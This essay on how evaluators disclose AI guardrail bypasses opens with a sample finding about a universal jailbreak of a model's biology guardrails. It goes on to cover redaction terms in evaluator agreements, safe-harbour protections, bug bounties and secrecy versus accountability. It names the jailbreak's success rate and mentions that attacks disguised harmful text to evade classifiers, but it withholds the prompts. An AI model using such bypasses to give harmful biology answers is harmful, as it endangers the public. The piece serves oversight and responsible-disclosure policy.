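> The team found a universal jailbreak of Model X's biology guardrails. One expert found it in 31 hours, with access to classifier scores and a helpful-only model. It also works from an ordinary account with every guardrail running, where it produced a useful answer to 41 of 50 harmful requests (82%; 95% confidence interval 69% to 91%). The team reported it on 3 March, and the developer retrained its output classifier on 21 March. In a retest on 28 March, the jailbreak and 300 varied rewordings of it produced no useful answers. The team has not tested later models. It has withheld the jailbreak's wording, the requests and the answers. The developer required one redaction, of the classifier's blocking threshold, and this redaction does not affect these conclusions.

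The finding describes access twice, once for discovering the jailbreak and once for using it, because only discovering it required special access. If the team had mentioned only the scores and the helpful-only model, readers might have concluded that ordinary customers posed no risk. The finding also includes a sentence about later models, because readers used to software would probably assume that the fix was permanent.

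The sample doesn't mention the type of attack. Once a retest shows that the bypass no longer works, the team could add a short description, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it disclosed that some attacks disguised harmful text to evade its classifiers. Other developers can use the description to check their own systems. If the bypass still works, the team should leave the description out, because even a short one would narrow an attacker's search.

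### Who controls publication

All of this assumes the evaluator is free to publish. In November 2025, OpenAI required assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One of the contract excerpts made the agreement's own terms confidential, so an evaluator who followed it strictly couldn't have told readers what it had agreed to. Another ended most of the secrecy after two years but protected trade secrets for as long as they remained trade secrets.

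In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the companies' negotiations, who said that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

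Ten days later, Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. How freely they can share depends on which of three tiers they belong to, as CNA reported. METR, in the top tier, publishes without Anthropic's approval, while evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need it.

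OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, says that the four assessors can publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements, and thezvi quotes the main terms of Apollo Research's agreement.

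| Evaluator and company | Who approves the report | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | METR | Narrowly defined confidential details | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Potentially anything | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
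| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

Transluce is studying OpenAI's alignment tests, not its guardrails. The ban on publishing results from internal-only models would be a serious obstacle if it applied to a guardrail test. A helpful-only model is normally internal, so the evaluator couldn't publish the score that shows how much ability the guardrails were holding back.

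OpenAI has agreed not to redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. This is a good rule, but it would be hard to apply to guardrails. A finding that a classifier misses most attacks in one language would both embarrass the developer and help attackers, so the developer would nearly always have a legitimate reason to redact it. Setting a date from which the evaluator may publish such findings would work better than arguing over the developer's motives.

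Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a filter was off for a week in March. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

Critics find this too restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face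 break-in, and the stated grounds for firing them involved sharing information with an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Telling readers what is missing

An evaluator who has to accept redactions can still keep the right to tell readers how much the redactions matter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. METR has used the same right more than once.

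A guardrail report could follow the pattern of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's report opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

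METR later lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It says that this list and the notes in the text together describe every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe at all without revealing what was redacted.

METR also assessed the redactions in its 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, and found them justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a later risk report, one covering the report as METR first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's changes. Readers could therefore see the original criticisms, including that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

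For a jailbreak, the list might include the miss rate in each language, the blocking threshold and the developer's own test results. Each item would have a note on whether the evaluator saw it, whether readers can see it, and which conclusion depends on it. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement, but they know which conclusions require that trust.

### Evaluators without a contract

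Many people who find jailbreaks have no agreement with the developer. Attacking a model's guardrails may break the terms of service, and they can lose their accounts or, in principle, be sued. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. That October, US copyright officials turned down a request to exempt research on generative AI from the law against getting round technical locks.

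Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI treats research that follows its disclosure policy as authorised under US computer-crime law and promises not to bring claims under copyright law. It also partly waives terms of service that would restrict the research. In return, researchers must report promptly, stay within the systems the policy covers and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI permits disclosure. Anyone who threatens to publish to force a response loses the protection.

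OpenAI wrote this policy for software flaws, so a researcher with a jailbreak should check that it applies before relying on it. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop an automated system from banning the researcher's account. The promise binds only OpenAI, so it doesn't protect the researcher from other companies if the same jailbreak works on their models.

The EU's Code of Practice gives some evaluators firmer protection. Companies that sign it commit not to take legal action against independent evaluators to whom they have given access for monitoring released models, if those evaluators test responsibly and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. This exception could easily cover a working jailbreak,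 but it would be harder to apply to a success rate. The Code does little for people whom no company has accepted as evaluators.

Bug bounties give researchers permission to test a model and offer money for what they find, but usually require them to keep it confidential. OpenAI's bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5, announced in August 2025, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Confidentiality is sensible for the jailbreaks themselves, but if the agreement has no end date and the company publishes no totals, the public can't tell how many people won, if any. Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons shows that a company can release such figures without releasing the jailbreaks.

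### Secrecy against accountability

People who want to keep bypasses secret have a better argument than software companies did for hiding flaws. When a flaw in ordinary software becomes public, customers can use the details to protect themselves, by installing an update or switching off the affected feature. Customers of a hosted AI model can't do either. Only the developer can change the guardrails, and it already has the report. Other developers can receive the report privately. So the people who gain most from seeing the jailbreak's exact wording are likely to be those who want to use it, and it may work for them again if the weakness returns in the next model.

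Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related argument about METR's October assessment. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster and so worsened the risks that worried METR. McCandlish also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Because these reasons can both be true, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is protecting the public or itself.

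The same assessment is also good evidence for the other side. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone couldn't have known this. A developer could just as easily publish an overly favourable account of its guardrails, and both Anthropic and OpenAI stand to lose a great deal of money if their reputations suffer.

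A company's right to approve reports can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators test a company's guardrails and four find serious weaknesses. If the company blocks two of those four reports, readers will see eight reports, two of which describe serious weaknesses. The share of evaluators who found serious weaknesses will look like 25% when it is really 40%.

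Secrecy also prevents replication. Researchers who can't see an attack can't check whether the evaluator graded the answers properly, or whether the fix stops anything beyond the exact text in the report. Machine learning's long record of broken defences exists largely because researchers published their methods. UK AISI researchers published their black-box technique for finding jailbreaks, so they evidently saw value in sharing methods.

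Separating the facts about a bypass from the bypass itself resolves much of the dispute. An attacker learns little from knowing that an expert needed 31 hours, that the jailbreak worked on 82% of requests and that the developer took 18 days to fix it. Customers, journalists and legislators need these facts to compare companies' guardrails. A developer should have to give a specific reason for withholding any of them, and that reason should no longer apply once the fix has passed its retest. The wording of a jailbreak that still works should stay private by default.

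Replication is harder because it requires the method. A second evaluator could repeat the attack under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether the results matched. Once a jailbreak has stopped working on current models, vetted researchers could apply to see its text. An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day it goes to the developer. The hash is a short string computed from the file, and any change to the file would produce a different one. If the report is published later, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't been altered. Until then, the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, provided the file includes some random text so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

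Somebody with authority over the company should see the full report in the meantime. Transluce will give its complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about redactions there. This makes it harder for executives to suppress a finding, but the committee is part of the foundation's own board, and outsiders may never learn what it did with the report.

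A regulator would be more independent. It could receive every full report, publish a summary and order a fix if a developer delayed. But it would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an obvious target for theft. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping only the measurements, dates and grades and leaving the jailbreak texts with the developers, who would have to produce them on request.
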